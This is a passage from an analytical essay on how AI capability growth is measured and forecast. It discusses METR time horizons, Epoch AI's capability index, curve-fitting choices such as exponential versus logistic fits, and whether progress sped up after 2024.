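Now suppose an AI model's ability, measured on the same scale as difficulty, rises by one unit a year. Each year, the hardest task it can do becomes one unit harder, and the time people need for that task grows by a factor of 2.7. The horizon grows exponentially even though the model's ability grows linearly.

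This explanation overlaps with the one based on errors, because complex tasks often contain simpler ones. A shopping trip, for example, consists of driving to the shop, finding the goods and driving home. If each level of complexity combined three tasks from the level below, task lengths would go from 1 minute to 3, 9 and 27 minutes, and the extra difficulty would come entirely from the extra steps.

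But the two explanations differ for tasks such as copying out a thousand numbers and finding a one-line proof, which might each take a person a day. An AI model should be more likely to fail at the copying if errors per step matter most, but at the proof if difficulty does. Ord points out that AI models can quickly do some rote mathematics that would take people extremely long, which suggests that the time a task takes people doesn't by itself make it hard for a model.

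Nguyen and Fithian found that fitted difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which conflicts with both explanations. With a constant failure rate, a model that completes 95% of two-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks. Difficulty should also have risen over that range if it grew steadily with the logarithm of human time. The logarithmic relationship is therefore only an approximation.

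*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to test the relationship beyond METR's 228 tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI models' results and calibrates these estimates to human completion times, so it can predict the times for new benchmarks without a human study for each. Accurate predictions on many benchmarks would show that the relationship isn't peculiar to METR's tasks.

### Whether minutes or index points measure capability

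METR's corrected estimates of the 50% horizon are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about three months later. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the earlier model's entire horizon. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5, which is very hard to believe.

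Both estimates have wide error ranges, and on the 80% horizon the same upgrade added less than all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on this example, because any quantity that doubles gains as much as it had gained in its whole history. The world economy does this too, and economists don't find it absurd, because output is what they want to measure. The argument shows that most people don't mean task length when they talk about capability, not that measuring task length is wrong.

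On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade looks more ordinary, at 1.3 doublings, or about a tenth of the distance from a two-second horizon to that of Claude Opus 4.5. But a logarithmic scale also gives odd results. Going from one second to two counts as much as going from one month of work to two, and a model that can do nothing would be infinitely far below GPT-2.

The best argument for measuring task length in minutes is that employers often pay for labour by the hour. Sinha and colleagues argue that if an AI model's economic value also comes from the length of tasks it can complete, scores on short tasks will understate the benefits of further progress. This seems right for work that nobody can divide up and check along the way. If such a job takes 40 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon might do it, and the hours directly measure how much paid work that would replace.

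Most work can be divided, though, and for that work a longer horizon mainly reduces supervision. Suppose a project would take a person 32 hours, and someone reviews an AI model's work each time it reaches its horizon. With a one-hour horizon, that is 32 reviews, which take eight hours if each lasts 15 minutes. With a two-hour horizon there are 16 reviews, but each covers twice as much work and might take 25 minutes, for a total of six hours and 40 minutes. Doubling the horizon would then make the reviewer only 1.2 times as fast. These numbers are invented. Data on productivity and revenue are a better guide to usefulness than either chart.

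Hours are therefore a better unit than index points for measuring how large a job someone can delegate as a single task. But no one has shown that either scale is proportional to usefulness, let alone to capability in general.

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that no existing measure gives AI capability an interval scale. Such a scale would have to hold across two steps, from a test score to the trait the test measures and from that trait to what people care about. The ECI has trouble with the first step because its distances depend on the assumed link function. Time horizons do better there because minutes are a real unit, but they fail at the second step. Vocabulary is similarly easy to count in words, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 changes what a learner can say far more than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

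A commenter on the essay objects that the 0.85 correlation between the ECI and METR's time horizons partly validates the idea of a general ability. The correlation supports using the scales to rank models, but it can't show which scale has the right distances between models, because two scales can correlate strongly even if one is a stretched version of the other.

The essay seems right about current measures, but future ones may be different. Degrees on early mercury and alcohol thermometers also differed in size, and physicists eventually found a theory that gave temperature a scale independent of any liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability. Until they do, data can test the claim that the time horizon doubled, but the claim that capability doubled is too unclear to test.

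### What doesn't depend on the scale

An order-preserving transformation, such as taking the logarithm, changes the numbers on a scale but keeps their order. The table below shows an invented series of yearly records on three scales related by such transformations.

| Year | Horizon in hours | Doublings since year 0 | Square root of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
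| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.0 |

Progress speeds up in the second column, stays steady in the third and slows down in the fourth. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the scale, as do claims that one model is twice as capable as another or that one upgrade was larger than the next.

The models rank the same in every column. The date of each record, the year in which a model first reached an eight-hour horizon, and the time between two named levels are also the same. If one developer took six months to get from a one-hour to a four-hour horizon and another took twelve, the first was twice as fast over that stretch on any of these scales. Redrawing a fitted curve on a new axis also doesn't change the date at which it reaches a given horizon.

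To make such comparisons easier, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's chance of completing tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. A reader can then see when the chance of completing a four-hour task passed 50% without having to decide how much more capable that made the models. The chart still depends on METR's choice of tasks and on the fitted curves.

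A sudden change of pace is a partial exception to the rule about curvature. A smooth transformation can remove a gradual change in the trend, but if the trend bends sharply on a particular date, the transformation can only change the size of the bend. The scale itself can also have a bend, for instance where one set of tasks ends and a harder set begins, and progress will seem to change pace as models pass that point even if it doesn't.

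## Fitting exponential, logistic and faster curves to the same data

Forecasters who measure progress in minutes of human work can still disagree about the shape of the curve. METR's time horizons might be doubling at a steady pace, doubling ever faster or approaching a ceiling. A forecaster can fit each of these curves to the measured horizons and compare the errors. But there are only a dozen or so frontier models to fit, and which curve fits best depends on how the forecaster measures error.

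### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Most analysts use least squares. They take the gap between each measured horizon and the curve, square it, and look for the curve with the smallest average square. This average is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n)·Σ(hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

Here n is the number of AI models, hᵢ is the measured horizon of model i, and ĥᵢ is the curve's value on that model's release date. An analyst can do the same calculation with the gap between log hᵢ and log ĥᵢ.

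Suppose a curve is 20% too low for every model. The table shows how much this error counts for five models, using the horizons METR (2026) gives for its original tasks.

| AI model | Horizon | Error in minutes | Squared error in minutes | Error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 min | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 11.2 | 125 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 94 min | 18.8 | 353 | 0.22 |
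| GPT-5 | 138 min | 27.6 | 762 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 34.6 | 1,197 | 0.22 |

A given percentage error counts about a thousand times as much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as for GPT-4 when the curve is fitted in minutes, but equally for both when it is fitted in logarithms. A fit in minutes is therefore mostly a fit to the last few models, and it can be wrong about GPT-4 by a factor of ten with almost no effect on the total error.

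Fitting curves to the logarithm of the horizon seems a better default than fitting them to the horizon in minutes, because the uncertainty of a horizon grows with its length. METR's 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. The second interval is 27 times as wide in minutes, but in both the upper end is about four times the lower end. Least squares works best when all the measurements are about equally precise, which is roughly true here in logarithms but far from true in minutes.

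An analyst who thinks AI development changed recently might want the fit to depend mostly on the latest models. Leaving out the older models would be clearer than giving them almost no weight.

### Extra parameters and unseen data

A double exponential has one more parameter than an ordinary exponential and includes it as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse, whether or not it describes the process better.

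One remedy is to charge for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion does this for least-squares fits with the formula

AIC = n·ln(MSE) + 2k

where k is the number of parameters and a lower value is better. With 12 AI models, a third parameter is worth adding only if it reduces the mean squared error by at least 15%. A version of the criterion for small samples raises this to about 32%.

Cross-validation tests each curve on data left out of the fit, so the result depends on which data the analyst leaves out. If the omitted AI model comes from the middle of the series, nearly any smooth curve will come close to it, because the curve was fitted to the models before and after it. Leaving out the newest models is a better test of a forecast, but it leaves far fewer data points to test against, because only a few models are new at any time.

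Nguyen and Fithian cross-validated by leaving out families of tasks, which tested how success falls with task length but not the trend over time. They don't challenge METR's finding that growth has been exponential. Epoch AI does compare trends over time by how well they predict unseen data, in its study of whether progress has sped up.

No test of this kind can detect an error that affects all the data. When METR replaced its original tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The gap between them grew from four doublings to almost six. A curve that fitted the old horizons perfectly would not fit the new ones, although the AI models were the same.

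### Why a logistic curve hides its ceiling

The logistic formula is y = L / (1 + e^(−k·(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k the steepness and m the midpoint. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k·(t − m)). The logistic divided by this exponential is 1 / (1 + e^(k·(t − m))).

Now count time in doublings of the exponential. At n doublings before the midpoint, e^(k·(t − m)) equals 2^(−n), so the logistic lies below the exponential by the fraction

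s = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2^(−n)) = 1 / (1 + 2^n)

The next table works this out for a ceiling of 160 hours, which is about a month of full-time work.

| Doublings before the midpoint | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 h | 2.46 h | 1.5% |
| 4 | 10 h | 9.4 h | 6% |
| 3 | 20 h | 17.8 h | 11% |
| 2 | 40 h | 32 h | 20% |
| 1 | 80 h | 53 h | 33% |
| 0 | 160 h | 80 h | 50% |

The shortfall always equals the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached. At two doublings before the midpoint, for instance, the logistic is at 32 hours, which is 20% of 160. An analyst who knew the shortfall exactly could therefore find the ceiling by division:

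L = y / s

This formula also shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate. If the horizon is now 10 hours, the ceiling is 1,000 hours with a shortfall of 1%, about 170 hours with a shortfall of 6%, and about 90 hours with a shortfall of 11%. To estimate the ceiling, an analyst would have to measure the shortfall to within a few percentage points.

METR's horizon estimates are far less precise than that. Lee reports a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11 on the original tasks and about 4 on the newer ones. Even at the logistic's midpoint, the logistic and the exponential differ by a factor of two, which is smaller than the spread of any of these intervals.

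Comparisons between AI models are more precise, but not precise enough to detect the 10% or 20% differences that would reveal a ceiling two or three doublings before the midpoint.

The analyst also doesn't know the matching exponential and has to estimate it from the same horizons. A slightly slower exponential will account for part of the shortfall, so the visible gap will be smaller than the one in the table.

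### METR's comparison of curves

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports in its appendix that an exponential fitted the data with an R² of at least 0.96, measured on the logarithms of the horizons, for every version of the data and method METR used. A straight line and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. Because the data included only 12 frontier models, METR judged that any curve with more than two parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. It rejected the double exponential for this reason, and set aside more elaborate random-growth models because their forecasts are often extremely uncertain.

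METR set the logistic curve aside because it thought the time horizons measured so far couldn't show when, or whether, a plateau would come. That is a reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

An R² of 0.96 can leave room for other curves because the horizons cover such a large range. They run from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 94 minutes for o3, which is more than 11 doublings. If the models were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.96 would leave a typical error of about two-thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6. An R² of 0.98 would leave a factor of about 1.4.

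So much scatter would make a logistic curve hard to recognise. To detect a 20% shortfall from the exponential with reasonable confidence, METR would need 9 to 17 independent measurements of models all about two doublings before the logistic curve's midpoint, but its 12 frontier models were spread over six years. METR's data are therefore strong evidence for an exponential over a straight line, but only weak evidence for an exponential over a logistic curve whose ceiling is still some way off.

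### A logistic fit to 15 models

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a slowdown was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, by minimising the squared error in minutes. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They believed METR had ruled out an early plateau because the inflection point in its own logistic fit was far in the future. The appendix described above makes the weaker claim that such data can't date a plateau.

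The inflection date also gives the ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling then. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A curve between them would be at about 103 minutes on the inflection date of 6 June, so the implied ceiling is about 205 minutes. If the curve passed ten minutes above or below those two points, the ceiling would move by 20 minutes.

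Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for the slowdown, in the form of a two-part curve:

horizon = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

The first part represents the abilities of the underlying language model, and the second represents what developers add by training it to reason step by step. For models without this training, the reasoning part is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. The parts multiply, so a model with a base horizon of 20 minutes and a reasoning bonus of 400% would have a horizon of 100 minutes. Any improvement in the base would raise the total by the same percentage.

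When Ge and colleagues modelled both parts as logistic curves, the base part passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model. The reasoning part was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked steady because gains from reasoning made up for the slowdown in the base part.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which capability is a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Capability grows exponentially before the first midpoint, slows as each component passes its own midpoint, and levels off after the last. The theorem shows how several technologies can together produce a long, nearly exponential rise. But the plateau follows from the assumption that the number of components is fixed. They acknowledge this, and say the real question is whether there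 will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which the horizons can't show.

### What their error table can show

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The last column below is the square root of that error, which gives the typical error.

| Curve | What the fit minimised or maximised | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
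| Two-part, both parts logistic | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 min |
| Two-part, both parts splines | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part, both parts exponential | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 min |

The table can't rank the shapes of the curves. The logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is the only one of the five that was designed to score well on this measure. The two-part exponential in the last row turns into an ordinary exponential like METR's if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was more than eight times larger because it was fitted to a different objective. Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair.

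A fairer test would fit the exponential in minutes too. By a rough calculation from METR's published horizons, an exponential that passes through 97 minutes on 6 June 2025 and doubles every 187 days has a mean squared error of about 90 on the same 15 models, which removes most of METR's disadvantage. The logistic curve still scores better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but its lead depends on very few models. If a curve were off by the same percentage everywhere, the four newest models would contribute about nine-tenths of the squared error in minutes. The interval for the newest, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is 81 to 411 minutes, so differences of 5 or 10 minutes between the curves mean very little.

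The logistic curve also fits the older models very badly. If it has a ceiling of 205 minutes and passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it puts GPT-4 at about three seconds in March 2023, whereas METR measured more than five minutes. The error is enormous on a log scale but adds only about 2 to the mean squared error in minutes. So the curve describes the period since late 2024 fairly well, but not the whole trend.

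Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of their paper's limits. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, their two-part curve has more parameters than METR's, and nobody has validated the assumption that the parts multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and write that the data alone can't rule out either possibility. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is a stronger claim than these caveats allow. In the abstract, they still disclaim any rigorous forecast and call for better ways to evaluate such forecasts.

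### What happened to the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit. Its horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, about 40% above the implied ceiling. That result alone couldn't rule out the ceiling, because its confidence interval started below it, at 110 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed the interval's upper end, over 20 hours, to noise from limited data.

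METR measured later models on Time Horizon 1.1, so the 205-minute ceiling must be converted before it can be compared with their results. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Increases of that size would raise the ceiling to roughly 265 to 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 719 minutes, more than twice the converted ceiling, but the lower end of its interval, about 300 minutes, was still within the converted range. Claude Mythos Preview followed within months at 16 hours or more, which was at least three times the converted ceiling, so the original 205-minute ceiling was no longer believable.

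Scott Alexander made fun of the logistic forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but objects to assuming that it will end just when someone happens to analyse it. He writes that the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and that energy forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would stop growing. Both trends continued. He adds the logistic fit to this list because the next AI model released was well above the curve.

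He chose only failed predictions of a plateau as examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions come true. He also describes one trend that did stop, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limits before a better one replaced it, until nobody was willing to pay for the next. Ge and colleagues describe a very similar process.

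The failed estimate rules out a ceiling near three and a half hours. It also suggests that fitting a logistic curve measured in minutes to a few recent models is a poor way to find a ceiling. The true curve could still have a ceiling, since a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours would have been only 6% below its matching exponential when it reached Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

The later models also do not confirm the exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been under five hours in April 2026, or a little over seven after a generous conversion to the new tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was far above either figure. The two-part curve stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was also too low.

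### A default for trends nobody understands

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For anyone who doesn't know what drives it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

The reasoning is that we probably aren't observing the trend at a special moment. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, and the trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next r years is

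r / (t + r)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so t is seven years. This gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least another seven.

Alexander's rule is based on the time since a trend last changed shape. If AI progress changed pace in 2024, as Epoch AI concluded, the current trend is about two years old, and the rule gives a 50% chance of another change within the next two years. The rule doesn't predict the direction of that change, which could just as well be a speed-up. It is useful as a caution against assuming that a plateau is imminent, but it is a weak basis for a forecast.

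### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss took another approach in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple logistic curve to 15 finished horizons. Moss instead fitted the models' results on individual tasks and the trend over time together, using item response theory. Each AI model has an ability, and ability follows one of four curves over time:

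- a straight line
- a quadratic, which lets ability rise faster and faster
- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating S-curve with a ceiling

In Moss's fit, as in METR's formula, ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so Moss's linear trend in ability means that task length grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Under the quadratic trend, task length grows faster than exponentially.

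Moss compared the trends using a form of cross-validation that estimates how much probability each fit would give to a result if that result had been left out of the fitting. The logarithms of these probabilities, added over some 3,000 combinations of AI model and task, differed by at most about 6 points between the best and worst trends. That is a tiny difference for so many results. On average, the best trend gave the actual results a probability only about 0.2% higher than the worst did.

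Yet the forecasts differ by years. The table gives the mean date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss took the second threshold from the AI Futures Project's forecasts, where it is one possible requirement for an AI model that can fully automate coding. The last column gives the average doubling time between the two thresholds, which are 10.6 doublings apart.

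| Ability trend | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years | Average doubling time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 | 2.8 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 | 2.4 months |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | | |

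The linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. The saturating trend fits past data equally well but almost never reaches either horizon.

The near-tie is not very surprising, because when the analyst leaves out one task result, the same AI model's other results stay in the fit and still determine its ability at release. The test therefore measures how well each curve fits abilities that the data already determine, and all four curves can fit them. To distinguish the curves, an analyst would have to leave out the newest AI models entirely and predict their results, and even then, a handful of models released within a year or two might be too few.

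Older data could help distinguish the curves. A commenter familiar with METR's data noted on the post that it goes back to GPT-2, and guessed that the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then merged the old and new data and refitted all four curves. Their scores now differed by at most about 3 points. Adding the older models introduced a visible kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve followed well. Moss had not fitted a line with one bend, which might have done better than all four.

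Moss found some hints about the shape of growth in the data. The estimated power law curved upward, and among power laws Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. This doesn't exclude a plateau, because a power law can't level off at a ceiling. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from Moss's starting assumption, so the results contained almost no information about the date.

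Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the fits treat the human completion times as exact. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about which trend is right. Giving equal weight to the linear and quadratic trends would produce a range of 2028 to 2033 for the 125-year horizon, and giving any weight to the saturating trend would add a chance that AI models never reach it. Moss says the choice between trends ultimately depends on prior beliefs. Those who expect superexponential growth mostly cite AI models' growing role in AI research, which these fits don't include.

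The choice of curve also affects how long a stricter standard of success delays the forecast. Under Moss's marginal definition, the 125-year date moves back when the standard is an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length. The delay is 25 months on the linear trend, from July 2032 to August 2034, and 12 months on the quadratic trend, from December 2029 to December 2030. Reducing the horizon by a fixed factor causes a shorter delay when the horizon is doubling faster, so converting a disagreement about the present level of AI models into years requires choosing a curve first.

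## Whether progress has sped up since 2024

In Moss's combination of METR's old and new data, progress changed pace around June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for such a change by checking how well different curves predicted later AI models' results on four measures.

### Epoch AI's test

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with item response theory. One was a mathematics index based on results for individual questions in FrontierMath and other tests, including a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school competition. The other used only WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code.

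Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
| Line with at most one breakpoint | Two joined lines, or one | Changes once, on a date the fit chooses |
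| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, in case the result depended on which models it counted. The first dataset had only models that set a record, and the second had all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third had the best score available on each day, and the fourth was the same daily series with straight lines between the records.

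Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores, then repeated this as it added each later data point. The main result was the typical error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It also calculated errors for the next data point alone and for three, nine and twelve months.

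Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of a speed-up on that benchmark.

Epoch AI then repeated the comparison, leaving out single models or blocks of days, to check whether a few data points had determined the ranking. On individual measures, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split. The test is therefore good evidence against one constant pace since 2023, but it can't show whether progress changed pace once or keeps getting faster.

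Cross-validation keeps the later scores out of the fit, but the people choosing which curves to test already know those scores. In June 2024, a forecaster had no reason to include a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI hadn't released any. Epoch AI included that curve because it knew how important those models had become, which gave the curve an unfair advantage. Choosing the smooth curves didn't require this knowledge, and they also did well, so the evidence for a speed-up doesn't depend on it.

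The WeirdML result may reflect the benchmark's design. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on such conditions in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers can therefore improve these skills with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

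### The slow year after GPT-4

Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis in September 2026 and found slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning slope depends heavily on GPT-4, the first model in that series.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus set the next record, with 126.5. Over the following year, the record for non-reasoning models rose to 137.6, set by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Almost all the progress therefore came in the second year. A least-squares line through the nine records after GPT-4 rises by about 11 points a year, which is closer to 14 than to 6.

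GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the other scores stayed the same, moving GPT-4 from one end of that interval to the other would change the slope from about 9 points a year to about 5.

Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly during 2024. This fits Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which placed the ECI's breakpoint in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models therefore can't have caused all of the change. Epoch AI notes that several developments came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when a model answers.

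GPT-4 may have been far above the usual trend, in which case the slow year after it was a return to that trend. Measuring over a longer period partly tests this. In the earlier analysis's data, Google's GLaM scored 109 in December 2021 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. Scores therefore rose about 8 points a year over a period that includes both GPT-4's jump and the slow year. The later pace of 14 or 15 points a year is nearly twice as fast, so Epoch AI's estimate of a 90% speed-up seems more representative than the contrast between 6 and 14. But the interval for GLaM's score runs from 89 to 116, so the earlier pace is also uncertain.

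METR's doubling times depend on the start date in the same way. In January 2026, METR gave three estimates of the doubling time for its new set of tasks. A small correction in March lowered recent time horizons, which would lengthen these doubling times slightly.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
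| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

GPT-4's March and November 2023 versions had almost the same time horizon, just under four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months if measured from March 2023, but every three and a half months if measured from November, because the same growth took eight months less. Both averages are correct for their periods, so a forecaster choosing between them has to decide whether another slow year like 2023 is likely.

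The 196-day doubling time includes the recent models, so comparing it with 89 days understates how much the pace changed. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon grew from about two seconds to 3.6 minutes, doubling roughly every eight months.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a smaller change in METR's data, a 40% speed-up in October 2024. It probably used METR's original tasks, on which the gap between older and newer models was smaller.

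### Whether newer tests could create the bend

A change in the tests could make the charts bend upward even if AI models improved at a constant pace. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, the same gain in capability would raise scores by more, and an analyst who overlooked this would conclude that the models were improving faster.

The ECI's formula allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. A 5-point gain in capability adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds on an older benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and 1.0 on a newer benchmark with a slope of 0.2. If Epoch AI estimates both slopes correctly, it finds a 5-point gain on each. If it assigned a slope of 0.1 to both, the gain on the newer benchmark would look like 10 points.

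Such errors are most likely at the frontier, where few useful scores link the old benchmarks to the new. But they could explain the whole difference between 6 and 14 points a year only if Epoch AI had underestimated the slopes of newer benchmarks by a factor of 2.3 relative to older ones. That would be a very large error, though a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

METR's horizons are more exposed to this problem, because METR's formula has no separate slope for each task. Time Horizon 1.1 changed the tasks, and the gap between GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 grew from four doublings to almost six. The doubling time between those two models fell from 5.2 months to 3.6, so progress looked almost one and a half times as fast, even though the models and their release dates were the same. The new tasks may well be better, in which case the old ones understated progress.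 Either way, a change of this size in METR's doubling time could come entirely from the tasks.

The nearly flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve, between about 2 and 30 minutes, could also have distorted the trend, because models could have crossed it with little improvement. The frontier passed through it between 2023 and early 2025, just when progress seemed to speed up. In that case, the horizon's growth should have slowed once models got past 30 minutes, but it still doubled every three and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, rising from 214 to 719 minutes.

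Comparing models released at about the same time avoids the problem of changing tests. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model, came out six days apart and scored 142.7 and 135.2 on the ECI. A wrong slope could exaggerate this gap, but it is still evidence of a jump when reasoning models arrived. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress afterwards.

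The mathematics index is also evidence that the speed-up is not an artefact, because Epoch AI estimated a slope for every question and still found one. It did so shortly before it announced that about a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors, but faulty problems would tend to hold down the scores of strong models, so they probably didn't create the speed-up. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its result is what we would expect if changing benchmarks had produced the speed-up, but also if developers had improved some skills faster than others.

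Changes to the tests therefore probably exaggerate the speed-up, especially in METR's data, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Scoring models from 2023 to 2026 on one large, fixed set of tasks would be a much better way to check. Few sets could span that range, because most tasks that separated GPT-4 from its rivals are now too easy.

### Which AI models are on the chart

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside AI companies improves steadily by 12 points a year. If companies release a model once a year, the best public model is between 0 and 12 points behind, or 6 on average. With monthly releases, it is half a point behind on average. During the year in which companies switch to monthly releases, the average public score would rise by 17.5 points instead of 12, without any change in the underlying pace.

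This is why Epoch AI made a version of its data with straight lines between records. It also measured prediction errors day by day as well as model by model, so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more.

Charts of record-setters have a different bias, because the highest score is often partly luck. If several equally good models came out in one quarter, and their scores had random errors of typically 2 points, the best of three would on average score 1.7 points too high, and the best of ten 3.1 points too high. Going from three models to ten would therefore add 1.4 points to the record. That is about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year, so it could distort a short trend but not one covering two years. Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it included releases that hadn't set records.

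Unreleased models are harder to account for, because public charts date each model by its release, not by when its developer finished training it. If companies cut the time between the end of training and release from eight months to two over a year, the public would see 18 months of progress in 12. If they held models back for longer, perhaps over safety concerns, publicly visible progress would slow even if research didn't.

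Adding internal models solves this only if every model is dated the same way. If an analyst dated older models by their release but the newest by the end of its training, two months before release, a year of progress would seem to have taken ten months, and the pace would look 20% faster than it was.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, progress seemed as though it might be speeding up again. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the evidence for this before Claude Mythos Preview was weak. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend but well within the margin of error, and at 80% it was on or slightly below the trend.

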